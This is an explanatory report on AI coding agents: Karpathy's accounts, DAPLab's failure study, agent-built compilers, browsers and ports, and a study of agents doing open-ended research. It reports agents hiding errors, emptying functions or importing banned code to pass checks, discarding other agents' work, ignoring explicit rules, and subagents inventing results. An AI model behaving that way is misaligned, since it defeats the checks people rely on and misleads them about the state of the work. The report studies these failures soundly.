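Karpathy's later statements need more caution. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported on 19 May that he was joining the company to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on training models. In March he had told Guo that people inside AI companies feel pressure about what they say. Three weeks after the Axios report, he praised Claude Fable 5, writing that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap". His examples included dashboards, single-use apps, larger test suites and automatic optimisation of code. None of these has to meet one person's standard of clarity, as nanochat and microGPT did.

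### What an anecdote can pin down

These accounts give engineers a more specific error to look for than a benchmark score does. Karpathy named the component the agents tried to add (DDP), the routine that made it unnecessary and where that routine was. An engineer can test for the same error by writing a small training program with its own synchronisation routine, asking a current model to extend it and checking whether the model adds DDP.

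The accounts tell us much less about how often agents fail. Karpathy said that agents "kept" making these mistakes, which could mean five times in six or five times in a hundred. He didn't say which models he had been running in Claude Code and Codex. The only model he named was GPT-5 Pro, which he found surprisingly good at answering questions about the repository when he pasted in all of its code.

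There is also no comparison with people. A capable programmer new to nanochat might also have suggested DDP on the first day. Karpathy's complaint was that the agents persisted, and judging how unusual that is would require watching several newcomers work on the same code.

Some public contests, such as the nanoGPT speedrun, already have a record of human progress over time. METR (2026), which lists autoresearch among the anecdotes about agents contributing to AI research, proposes measuring agents against the speedrun's record. This kind of comparison would work for tasks with a score, but not for microGPT, where the result depends on whether a reader finds the code simple.

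### Nine ways that ordinary applications failed

Researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab collected failures more systematically. They built more than 15 applications with Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit by "vibe coding", in which the user describes what the program should do and does not read the code. They added features step by step, recorded every failure from small display faults to crashes, and sorted hundreds of them into nine patterns. They ran the tests in November 2025, with both Claude and Cline using Claude Sonnet 4.5.

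| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Layout and appearance | A calendar requested as a grid appears as one column of days |
| Keeping track of state | A to-do list ends up in the wrong order after the user drags an item |
| Business rules | A discount meant for a whole order applies only to certain items |
| Data management | Code updates a ticket using the wrong one of its two ID numbers |
| External services | Code uses a made-up access key, so the user sees a stock sentence instead of a summary |
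| Security | Ordinary users receive answers drawn from private code |
| Repeated code | Two functions contain the same connection code instead of sharing it |
| Awareness of the codebase | The agent writes a standard algorithm from scratch although a library provides it |
| Error handling | A request fails, but the screen still shows "Generating…" |

The discount example shows how a program can run normally and still be wrong. The rule was 10% off any order above $40, so the total for three $20 items should fall from $60 to $54. The agent's version took 10% off individual items costing more than $40, so this customer would pay the full $60. An order for a single $50 item would still get the right price.

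DAPLab's researchers emphasise that agents hide errors instead of reporting them, misread business rules, and make more mistakes as the number of files grows. Calendars, shops and to-do lists are among the most familiar programs, so unusual code can't fully explain what Karpathy saw.

Some of the errors closely match Karpathy's. With both the ticket that had two ID numbers and MenuGen, the agent picked a plausible but wrong identifier. The try-catch statements that cluttered nanochat only annoyed Karpathy, who read the code. In the journal app, similar code caught an error and recorded it in a developer console that users would normally never open, so "Generating…" stayed on the screen and DAPLab's users didn't know that anything had failed.

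The study gives a better idea of the range of errors than one engineer can, but it doesn't measure how common they are. DAPLab reports which tools showed each pattern without saying how often, and gives no count of the features that worked. It also has no comparison with professional programmers building the same applications. Some failures may be due more to the tools than to the models. The researchers attribute the layout errors to the agents being unable to see the interface, and a scaffold could change that by sending the model screenshots. All the testing took place just before the month in which Karpathy says agents began to work, so it can't confirm or refute his account.

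## Whole programs built by agents

In November 2025, DAPLab's agents were still misapplying discounts in small online shops. In February 2026, 16 agents wrote a C compiler that could build Linux. In the first half of 2026, other engineers had agents build a web browser, copy a popular web framework and translate half a million lines of code. These programs were much larger than DAPLab's applications, but people had long ago settled what a C compiler or a browser should do, and the engineers could give their agents that knowledge in a usable form.

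### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler from scratch in Rust. It had to be compatible with GCC and able to compile the Linux kernel. He made some of the design decisions, including how the compiler represents a program while optimising it, and left the details to the agents.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini's agents divided the work with none of them in charge. Each agent ran in its own sealed environment with its own copy of the code, and a loop started a new session whenever the last one ended. An agent claimed a task, usually the next most obvious problem, by adding a small text file to a shared folder, with a name such as "parse_if_statement". If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to choose another. After finishing a task, an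 agent merged the others' changes into its copy, sent back its own work and deleted the task's text file. Carlini also gave some agents standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or criticising the design.

He put most of his effort into the tests, because an agent with a faulty check will solve the wrong problem. He collected compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs, and added tests when he saw the agents making a new kind of mistake. The agents also couldn't tell how much time had passed and would run tests for hours, so he added a fast option that ran a 1% or 10% sample. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could notice when a change broke something, and the agents' different samples together covered all the tests.

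While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent worked on a different small open-source program. This division of work failed on the Linux kernel because the kernel is one enormous task. All the agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini solved this with a new test program that used GCC to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler to compile the rest. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files compiled by the agents' compiler. If it didn't, the test program recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again. If one file in 1,000 was miscompiled, halving the number of possible files each time would find it in about ten builds. The agents could now fix different bugs in different files, although they still had to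 look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

This check was far more useful than a single pass-or-fail result for the whole kernel, because it showed the agents where to look. It also required a finished C compiler.

### What the compiler could and could not do

The work took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The resulting 100,000-line compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It also compiled the database PostgreSQL, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom, and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. The agents had no internet access and used only Rust's standard library, but the model had probably seen the source code of other compilers in training.

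Carlini lists several defects in the agents' compiler. A PC with an x86 processor starts in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux limits the code for that mode to 32 kilobytes. The compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it hands this part to GCC, which Carlini calls cheating. The compiler's own assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into a finished program, were still buggy, and he used GCC's for his demonstration. Some projects would not compile. The compiled programs were less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. The compiler's Rust code was reasonable but far below an expert's standard.

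He tried hard to get the agents to fix several of these defects but mostly failed, because new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do.

Carlini's conclusion is better supported than most such claims because he had given earlier models the same project. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 came out only ten weeks later. He doesn't say whether the earlier models worked in the same 16-agent scaffold, so part of the improvement may come from the scaffold.

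Carlini had warned that the compiler was not a drop-in replacement for a real one, so users' complaints about the simplest program did not contradict him. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM and Clang, reviewed the agents' code and was generally impressed, according to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026). He saw the project as automating implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important, and he expected agents to take over much of the rewriting and translating of code.

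### A browser that "kind of works"

Wilson Lin of Cursor started FastRender, a browser, as a personal project in November 2025 to see what the newest models could do. It later became official research at Cursor. In January 2026, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced in a post that agents had built a browser that "kind of works" after a week without human intervention. Cursor reported that the browser had over a million lines of code. Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that Truell's post had more than 6 million views.

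Unlike Carlini's agents, Lin's had a hierarchy. Willison (2026) explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that planning agents divided the work into tasks, worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. Cursor said the agents used trillions of tokens. Lin told Willison (2026) in an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak. He found GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 better suited to the work than OpenAI's specialised coding model, because the instructions also covered how to operate without a user. He could stop a run after it had started, but he couldn't steer it.

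Lin put the published web standards in the project's files, and the agents cited them in comments throughout the code. The Rust compiler caught some errors. The agents also received screenshots of their rendered pages to compare with a reference image.

In Lin's demonstration, pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN were usable but a little slow to appear. JavaScript, the language that makes most modern pages interactive, was off because an agent had disabled it while others were still writing the engine that runs it. Another agent had brought in QuickJS, an existing engine, rather than wait. The agents also used Taffy, a library that does some of the page layout, although the browser was supposed to be built from scratch. Lin blamed his instructions, which hadn't specified what the agents had to write themselves.

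A programmer who posts as embedding-shapes tried to compile the code soon after the announcement. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), the programmer reported that automated checks were failing and that none of roughly the last 100 commits (saved changes) compiled cleanly.

Lin told Willison a week later that he had accepted small errors on purpose. Requiring every commit to compile would have made the agents wait for one another, and he said errors appeared at a stable rate and disappeared after a few commits. Both accounts can be true, because with 2,000 agents at work, each error may last only minutes while some part of the code is always broken. At the thousands of commits an hour that Lin described, 100 commits would cover six minutes or less, though the agents may have been working more slowly by then. But people who read that agents have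 built a browser will expect at least one version that compiles, and Cursor could have chosen and checked one before announcing the browser.

Software Improvement Group, a firm that assesses code quality, raised a different objection in *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), which gave the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of the systems the firm sees, and 2.1 out of 5 for architecture. The firm used its own commercial analysis product, and it acknowledged that Cursor had presented FastRender as an experiment. Lin had likewise told Willison that he was studying how agents coordinate and that the browser gave them something to work on.

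The programmer behind the first complaint then built a browser with a single Codex agent in three days. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, found the result really impressive. It displayed ordinary web pages with 20,000 lines of Rust and no outside Rust libraries, while Willison put FastRender at about 1.6 million lines. A fair comparison would run both browsers through the same web standards tests. Even so, one person steering one agent got far enough that it is hard to attribute what FastRender could display in January to the size of the swarm.

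### Copying a web framework for $1,100

Next.js is the most popular framework for building websites with React, a library for web interfaces. Cloudflare, which runs websites on its own network, wanted Next.js sites to work there without awkward conversions. Steve Faulkner, an engineering manager at Cloudflare, started using Claude to write a replacement called vinext on 13 February 2026. He reports in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that the work took more than 800 agent sessions and cost about $1,100 in total. Vinext covered 94% of the functions and settings that Next.js 16 offers to developers.

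Faulkner spent a couple of hours planning the architecture with the model. He then defined one task at a time, let the agent write code and tests, and merged the work if the tests passed. Some of the tests came directly from Next.js's test suite. He had to correct the agent regularly because it would confidently write something plausible that didn't match what Next.js does. He says he was the one who decided the architecture and priorities and recognized dead ends.

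In a benchmark on one test application, vinext prepared a site for release up to 4.4 times faster than Next.js. Only part of that speedup is due to the agents' work, because vinext runs on Vite, an existing build tool. The 4.4 figure comes from a version of Vite with a new bundler. With the older bundler, vinext was 1.6 times faster.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, objected that Cloudflare's announcement didn't say the project was experimental until midway through. Faulkner did give that warning its own heading, and wrote that vinext had not yet handled meaningful traffic at scale. But his opening paragraph called it a drop-in replacement and said customers were already running it in production. The customer he named was using it for a beta site. Vinext also couldn't yet prepare static pages in advance, as Next.js can.

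### Half a million lines from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program for running JavaScript outside a browser, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. Mistakes in doing so regularly caused crashes and memory leaks, and Rust's compiler would have caught many of those mistakes. In May 2026 he had agents translate all 535,496 lines into Rust. Anthropic had bought Bun in December, so Sumner was testing his employer's model, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

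Translating Bun from Zig to Rust with AI agents took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. He wanted a mechanical translation that changed the program's behaviour as little as possible. He first spent three hours with the model writing a guide to which Zig patterns should become which Rust patterns, then had agents work out how long each piece of data must stay in memory. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents at a time worked through all 1,448. Two other agents reviewed each change. They saw only the new code, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

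Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days. Early on, they used version-control commands that hid or discarded one another's work, so he banned those commands. When he asked them to make the code compile, some replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Others wrote long comments justifying their workarounds, and he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. When something went wrong, he usually changed the instructions and reran the agents instead of fixing the code himself.

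The translated code began with about 16,000 compiler errors. The main check was then Bun's existing test suite, which has more than 60,000 tests on Linux and makes over a million individual comparisons. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked on the new program unchanged. Sumner merged the translation once all the tests passed on six platforms, after confirming that the agents had not skipped any.

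Even this suite missed 19 known regressions, features that worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's "assert" always runs the code inside it. The agents replaced it with Rust's "debug_assert!", which release builds omit along with the code inside it. One such assertion contained a call needed to update a web page while a developer edits it, so the feature worked in test builds but failed for some users. In another case, an agent left a temporary value of 64 in place, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could record from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects needed.

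Sumner's team fixed all 19. The new version was 2% to 5% faster in his benchmarks and used 609 megabytes in a memory test, down from 6,745, partly because of work done after the translation. Anthropic has shipped it inside Claude Code since 17 June. Willison confirmed this in July by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy. Bun had not yet made the Rust version a standard release; Willison found it only in the channel for early testers.

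Cursor's agents also moved the interface of the company's own product from one web library to another. The work took over three weeks, adding 266,000 lines of code and removing 193,000. Cursor said the new code was passing automated tests but still needed careful review.

### An app that needed more than code

Kapoor and colleagues chose a simple iPhone app for their first trial because they wanted to test all the work besides programming. Claude Opus 4.6 had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get through Apple's review. It made two errors, only one of which needed a person to step in.

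Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000, but building and submitting the app accounted for only $25. Most of the rest went to checking whether Apple had reached a decision. Checking every few hours would have cost little, so the expense reflects how this agent waited rather than how hard the job was. Carlini's agents had similar trouble with time when they ran tests for hours.

### Rebuilding programs from the outside

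All of these are single projects that somebody chose. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, sets a comparable task for 25 programs, including a calendar utility, cryptography tools and interpreters for programming languages. An agent gets sample tests and can read the original program's documentation and run the program without limit, but it can't see the source code or use the internet. A task counts as solved only if the new program produces exactly the same output as the original on every test. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests so that the agent can't pass by storing the answers.

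Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists, in 14 hours for $251. The researchers estimate that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The new version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, but the benchmark's strict rule counts this near-perfect copy as a failure.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that when the benchmark launched in June 2026, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. All the models could reliably rebuild the small programs, but none could rebuild any of the largest. One run on a very large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Failed attempts typically still passed at least 90% of the tests. Every task came with the same kind of specification and checks, so a lack of these can't explain the failures on the largest programs.

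The original programs are open-source, so the models may have seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for signs of memorisation. The models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the results, though the researchers don't rule out that it helped.

### What the agents had to begin with

| Build | Model | Time and cost | Description of the goal | Checks | Existing program |
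|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 weeks, just under $20,000 | Compatibility with GCC | Compiler test suites, real programs to compile | GCC, for locating faults |
| FastRender | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | About a week for the longest run, trillions of tokens | Web standards | Rust compiler, reference images | Some borrowed libraries |
| vinext | Claude | Under a week, $1,100 | Next.js documentation | Tests from Next.js and new ones | Next.js to copy, Vite to build on |
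| iPhone app | Claude Opus 4.6 | About $1,000 | A simple app that meets Apple's rules | Apple's review | None needed |
| Bun in Rust | Claude Fable 5, pre-release | 11 days, $165,000 | The Zig code and a translation guide | Over a million comparisons | All of Bun's source code |
| gotree | Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 hours, $251 | Documentation | Sample tests | The original, without its source code |

Most of these programs were new examples of familiar kinds of software. Nobody had written this particular C compiler in Rust, but C is decades old and textbooks cover its difficulties. Bun's agents had the least left to invent, since even the division into files already existed. Their remaining difficulty was the mismatch between two languages, which caused most of the 19 regressions. Gotree's agent had more to work out because, although it knew what the program did, it had to devise a structure for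 the code.

Builds with more thorough checks produced more complete results. Bun had the most thorough tests and went into daily use, whereas FastRender's reference images could show that a page looked wrong but not why. Better checks may have caused the better results, but Bun's agents also used a model released five months after FastRender's, and they were translating existing code. Faulkner credits vinext's success to the documentation, the test suite, Vite and a capable model, and says the project would not have worked nearly as well if any one of them had been missing. A second attempt without the borrowed tests would show whether he is right about them, and at $1,100 it would be affordable.

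When the agents got stuck, they also took shortcuts that satisfied the immediate check but avoided the hard part. The C compiler passes its 16-bit code to GCC, a FastRender agent imported somebody else's JavaScript engine, and Bun's agents emptied functions that wouldn't compile. Human programmers borrow code and postpone work too, and the FastRender agent reportedly meant to replace the engine later. But engineers usually know which shortcuts would defeat the purpose of a project, while Lin and Sumner found that they had to tell the agents.

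### Where the defects lay

Gaps in function are the best documented, because tests reveal them and the authors mostly listed them. Speed depended on whether the agents had a fast design to copy. Bun kept its old architecture and became slightly faster. The agents that built the C compiler had to work out their own optimisations, and the programs it compiled were slow.

The evidence on security is thin. Bun's reviewing agents caught several dangerous memory errors in code that had compiled successfully. The team has since completed 11 rounds of security review, but these used Anthropic's own tool and so are not an outside audit. Passing a test suite is weak evidence of security, because most tests check that a program handles ordinary requests, while attackers send requests its developers never imagined. Carlini, who used to look for security holes for a living, wrote that programmers deploying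 software they had never personally verified was a real concern.

Maintainability looks like the most persistent weakness. The compiler broke more often as it grew, and FastRender scored badly for structure. Bun avoided the problem by staying close to code that its team already understood. Newer models still have this weakness. The data company Snorkel AI runs a benchmark of how code deteriorates over 196 checkpoints in 36 problems, and its results include models released in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, at its higher effort setting, met every requirement at about 16% of checkpoints, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so at about 14%. Both got the core behaviour working at around 70% of checkpoints.

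### How much the agents designed

These builds are strong evidence that agents can keep doing productive engineering for days or weeks when they can use a program to find what is still wrong. Two years of work on autocomplete would not have led people to expect agents to write a compiler that builds Linux, and Carlini had not expected one so early in 2026. The evidence about original design is much weaker, partly because "design" covers two different jobs.

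One is organising the internals of a program whose purpose is settled. Agents did this for gotree and for much of the compiler and the browser. But MirrorCode compares only outputs, so a badly organised program scores as well as a well-organised one. The assessments of the compiler and the browser suggest that the agents were not strong at organising code.

The other is deciding what a program should do when no earlier program provides the answer. Vinext has one such feature, which reads Cloudflare's traffic data and prepares in advance only the pages that people visit. Faulkner describes the feature as experimental and doesn't say who thought of it, though he says he made the architectural decisions himself. The question hardly arose in the other builds. The most inventive part of several projects was the system for coordinating the agents, and Carlini, Lin and Sumner each directed that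 work themselves.

A harder trial would use a newly invented programming language with unusual rules. Agents would write a compiler from the language's written definition, with no existing compiler to consult and no access to the testers' test suite. Experienced engineers could then add a feature to the finished compiler and record how much of it they had to rewrite. This would test the first kind of design under unfamiliar conventions. Testing the second kind would require the agents to help decide what the language was for.

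## Open-ended AI research graded by the original authors

The engineers who had agents write a C compiler or translate Bun knew in advance what the finished program should do. A researcher with a new question has no such description and must decide which experiment would answer the question and whether the answer is worth publishing. In the summer of 2026, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and their co-authors tested agents on this kind of work. They took a central question from each of two unpublished papers, had Claude Opus 4.8 spend six days on each question, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* calls this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the human authors without seeing their findings.

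They wanted an alternative to the usual tests of AI research. Benchmarks give the agent a score to improve, so they don't test whether it can choose what to measure. Some developers have instead sent agent-written papers to blind peer review. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, entered three papers by its AI Scientist system at a 2025 conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But peer reviewers often disagree. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave a set of papers to two committees, which reached opposite decisions on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many cheap papers and mention only the accepted ones. Authors who have spent months on a question are harder to impress than peer reviewers, and an agent can't look up their findings if they haven't been published.

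### Personalities and patient records

David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute supplied a question about the personalities of chatbots. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on chosen text, can make a chatbot more formal or more cheerful. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones leaves a difference, Δ, that represents the trait. In principle, a developer could then mix traits by adding these differences to the original weights w:

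w′ = w + a × Δ(formal) + b × Δ(cheerful)

where a and b set the strength of each trait. The agent had to find a way of changing behaviour through the weights, show whether the traits combine independently, and test whether they affect some behaviour it had not trained for.

The other question came from Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. A hospital could give TabPFN past patients' records and diagnoses along with new patients' records, and get predicted diagnoses for the new patients without further training. The predictions can get worse without warning if the new patients differ from the old ones. The agent had to design an alarm that, without access to the correct diagnoses, goes off when accuracy has fallen and stays silent when the patients have changed but accuracy hasn't. The design also had to use a property specific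 to models like TabPFN.

Each agent ran in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that works with models from several companies. It had a Linux machine, rented GPUs, web access and $3,000 of credit for model calls. It could check its spending and remaining time at any point, and could pass work to subagents, which are other copies of the model with their own instructions. One subagent served as a referee and saw only the finished paper and the NeurIPS review form. The agent could also use three outside AI reviewing services.

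The human authors wrote the questions without hinting at a good approach and helped set the budgets. Kirgis and his co-authors intervened three times during the runs. They repaired a bug in OpenClaw, and they extended the deadline from five days to six when both agents submitted drafts that their own referees had rated a "weak reject". They also asked for a more readable version of each paper because the originals were hard to follow.

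### Two rejections

| Criterion | Personalities | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The personality agent studied five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) without a principled reason for choosing them, and its results didn't hold when it expanded the list to ten. It measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list typical of that trait. Africa pointed out that this could be circular, since a model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words. The agent also reported in its main result that, in a fair comparison, changing the weights worked no better than activation steering, an existing method that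 alters a model's internal signals while it runs.

The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal exists, which Nguyen called a "huge leap". The agent also reported that no alarm can detect a change in the relationship between records and diagnoses if the mix of patients stays the same. That follows from the definition of the problem, because the alarm never sees the diagnoses and the new records would look exactly like the old ones.

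The agent's one positive result was a simpler alarm based on how confident the model was in its predictions. It beat two published methods on artificially altered data, scoring 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it scored only 0.60 on real data. Nguyen judged that the method was either identical to one earlier proposal or part of another.

Africa did find one of the personality agent's results significant. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. The agent trained models on only the style of such answers, and they picked up the style without the bad behaviour. But Africa suspected that no misalignment appeared largely because the agent's training sets were small and home-made. The agent's own referee called the result close to true by definition. The experiment would need better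 training data before anyone could rely on the result.

### The engineering worked

Both agents ran hundreds of experiments and used hundreds of hours of GPU time without getting stuck. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the TabPFN agent found the cause and fixed it. The agents sent drafts to the outside reviewing services, collected the replies from their email and typeset complete papers. The OpenClaw bug was the only technical problem a person had to resolve.

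The agents were also careful with their results. A repeat of the TabPFN experiments on a second model briefly seemed to overturn the agent's negative finding, but the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case before the final draft. The researchers found no reward hacking in the logs or code. Each agent began with a bold claim and dropped it when the evidence went against it. Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper the lowest possible overall score but praised its honest account of its limitations.

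The writing was much weaker. NeurIPS would have rejected both papers without review because their text ran onto a tenth page, one over the limit. The personality paper had no charts in its main text and listed 16 references, while the human authors' paper had 15 figures and 52 references.

### How the agents settled on weak ideas

The team attributes the failures to five causes: the agents misjudge what is good enough to publish, respond uncreatively to criticism, fail to abandon unpromising approaches, have poor awareness of time and money, and stop following their early instructions (instruction drift).

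The agents showed poor judgement early on. The personality agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but after five hours it had some basic positive results from one and dropped the other two. The TabPFN agent settled on its main finding 40 hours earlier than planned.

The researchers had seen this haste in their trial runs and had tried to prevent it by barring agents from writing until they had explored for 48 hours. An agent could start sooner if a subagent, which was another copy of the same model, judged the exploration sufficient.

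The agents also tested their most ambitious hypothesis first, with small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data, and rarely came back to it. If a sound idea produces a clear result in only 30% of such experiments, an agent that tests it once and moves on will discard it 70% of the time. An agent that goes through its ideas this way, from best to worst, will often end up with a weak one even when the best was right.

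That explanation fits the TabPFN run less well than the team's account suggests. The agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. Nguyen, who has worked on the problem, agreed that the signals it tried don't work, so dropping them quickly may have been correct. Its mistake was using the more than 100 hours it had left to defend the claim that nothing could work, instead of looking for a seventh approach.

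The researchers acknowledge that they required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure, which may have encouraged this. But the agents could have started again using subagents that had no record of the failed attempts. They routinely used subagents for other work, but rarely to try a fresh approach.

### Criticism that changed little

The agents' own referees never recommended accepting a draft, and they spotted many of the faults the human authors later complained about. The personality agent's referee called the traits "hand-picked" and asked how a fixed word list could measure verbosity. The TabPFN agent's referee objected that the failure of six statistics did not prove that no signal could help.

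The agents sometimes responded by doing substantial work. After its first rejection, the personality agent ran the stronger experiments its referee had demanded, and a later comparison overturned its main claim. More often, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims until they could describe the paper as honest. Africa wrote in a progress report that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

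The referees' reports may have made it hard to set priorities, because they listed fatal objections alongside many minor ones. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside service, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

The team thinks AI is better at judging research than producing it. If the judgements are reliable, developers could use them to train agents, which might then improve quickly. But both papers deserved rejection, so a referee that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Giving the same referees the human authors' papers, mixed with poor ones, would be an inexpensive way to check whether they can tell good research from bad.

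Co-authors disagree about what was missing. Some see a lack of creativity, while others see faulty reasoning or an inability to let go of an early belief. These explanations suggest different remedies, and two runs are too few to decide between them.

### Unspent money and forgotten rules

Both agents left most of their money unspent, using $1,130 and $1,235 according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. One declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its referee had rejected the paper again. An agent can reread and revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon, but the researchers suggest that agents don't realise how quickly they can work because they learn about time from text written by people.

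The unspent money probably didn't cause the rejections. The researchers expect that more time would have produced longer papers with the same central faults. If they are right, stopping early looks more like another result of the agents' poor judgement than a separate cause of failure.

The agents also ignored explicit rules about the length of the paper and abstract, how long to explore, and the use of reviewers. Each agent had one paid credit for refine.ink, the strongest reviewing service available to it, but only one agent used its credit. The agents acknowledged the exploration rules early on but later stopped following them, which the researchers attribute to details lost during context compaction.

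OpenClaw may have made this worse. A bug in it crashed sessions, and the team's fix restarted the agent with a pointer to its files and a short summary of the error. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the other, and each restart lost some context. The team considers the effect small because both runs had similar faults despite the different numbers of restarts. But this compares only one run of each kind, and even five restarts could make the agent lose an instruction.

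### The same question for GPT-5.6 Sol

To check whether OpenClaw was the problem, the team gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, with the same time and budget. Whenever the agent stopped with resources left, a surrounding program had another copy of the model review the paper, then gave the agent the review and had it continue working.

This agent also ran experiments that were too small, produced nothing original and submitted a paper with misformatted figures. However, it found and used a real dataset in which the population had changed, whereas the Claude agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. It also recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result.

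It had the opposite budget problem from Claude. It spent all $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. Most of the money went to testing hypotheses, and only a few hundred dollars remained when it started writing. The team classes both problems as poor resource awareness, but a developer would need to fix them differently.

The repeat makes it much less likely that a fault specific to OpenClaw explains the results. However, it covers only one question, and the team spent less effort preparing its scaffold. The published reviews from human authors cover only the two Claude papers, so the judgement that the repeat's paper was similarly weak is the team's own.

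### What twelve collaborators expected

Before the main runs, the team asked twelve collaborators to estimate the chance that the original authors would give a paper at least a weak accept. The collaborators knew the details of the scaffold but not the research questions. Their median estimate was 30%, and individual estimates ranged from 10% or less to 95%.

| Event | Collaborators who expected it | Outcome |
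|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 | Yes |
| A loop of errors the agent couldn't escape | 9 of 11 | No |
| Selective reporting of results | 7 of 11 | The team found none |
| Obvious formatting faults | 7 of 11 | Yes |
| Misreporting of an experiment | 4 of 11 | Only by subagents, and the main agent corrected it |
| A catastrophic action | 2 of 11 | No, although one agent saved an access token in its code repository |

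The collaborators correctly predicted the shortcuts but were too pessimistic about the engineering. Seven of the twelve also predicted that any failure would be mainly due to a lack of creativity and judgement, the explanation the team later adopted. This shows some foresight, but several of the same people helped interpret the results and may have seen what they expected. Readers can consider that possibility because the predictions were recorded in advance.

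### Objections and replies

The study consists of five runs: two trials with reasoning switched off, the two graded runs and the GPT-5.6 Sol repeat. Even if the two questions were a random sample, two failures would be compatible with a success rate as high as 78%. The sample wasn't random, because the team chose questions from papers it considered good enough for a top conference, and much everyday AI research is less ambitious. The team replies that the faults recurred in all five runs and that detailed grading takes experts days.

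The graders were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa complained that the agent had missed the point of the human authors' paper, but marked this as a comment that would not belong in a review. Someone who had never seen the human authors' paper might have been more generous. The most damaging criticisms depend less on taste, however. For example, anyone familiar with statistics can see that six failed signals don't show that every signal will fail.

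The team has published the reviews and invites other experts to judge the agents' work. For now, those experts can fully judge only one paper. The human authors' TabPFN paper was not yet public when the study appeared, so the team withheld the corresponding agent's paper and detailed logs.

The study also has no human comparison. The original authors worked for months, and their training runs used far more GPU time than the agents had. The team points out that each agent had only one question from its paper to answer and left resources unused. A graduate student with six days and the same budget would be a better comparison. The student might also fall short of NeurIPS standard, but it would be useful to know whether they tried a seventh signal.

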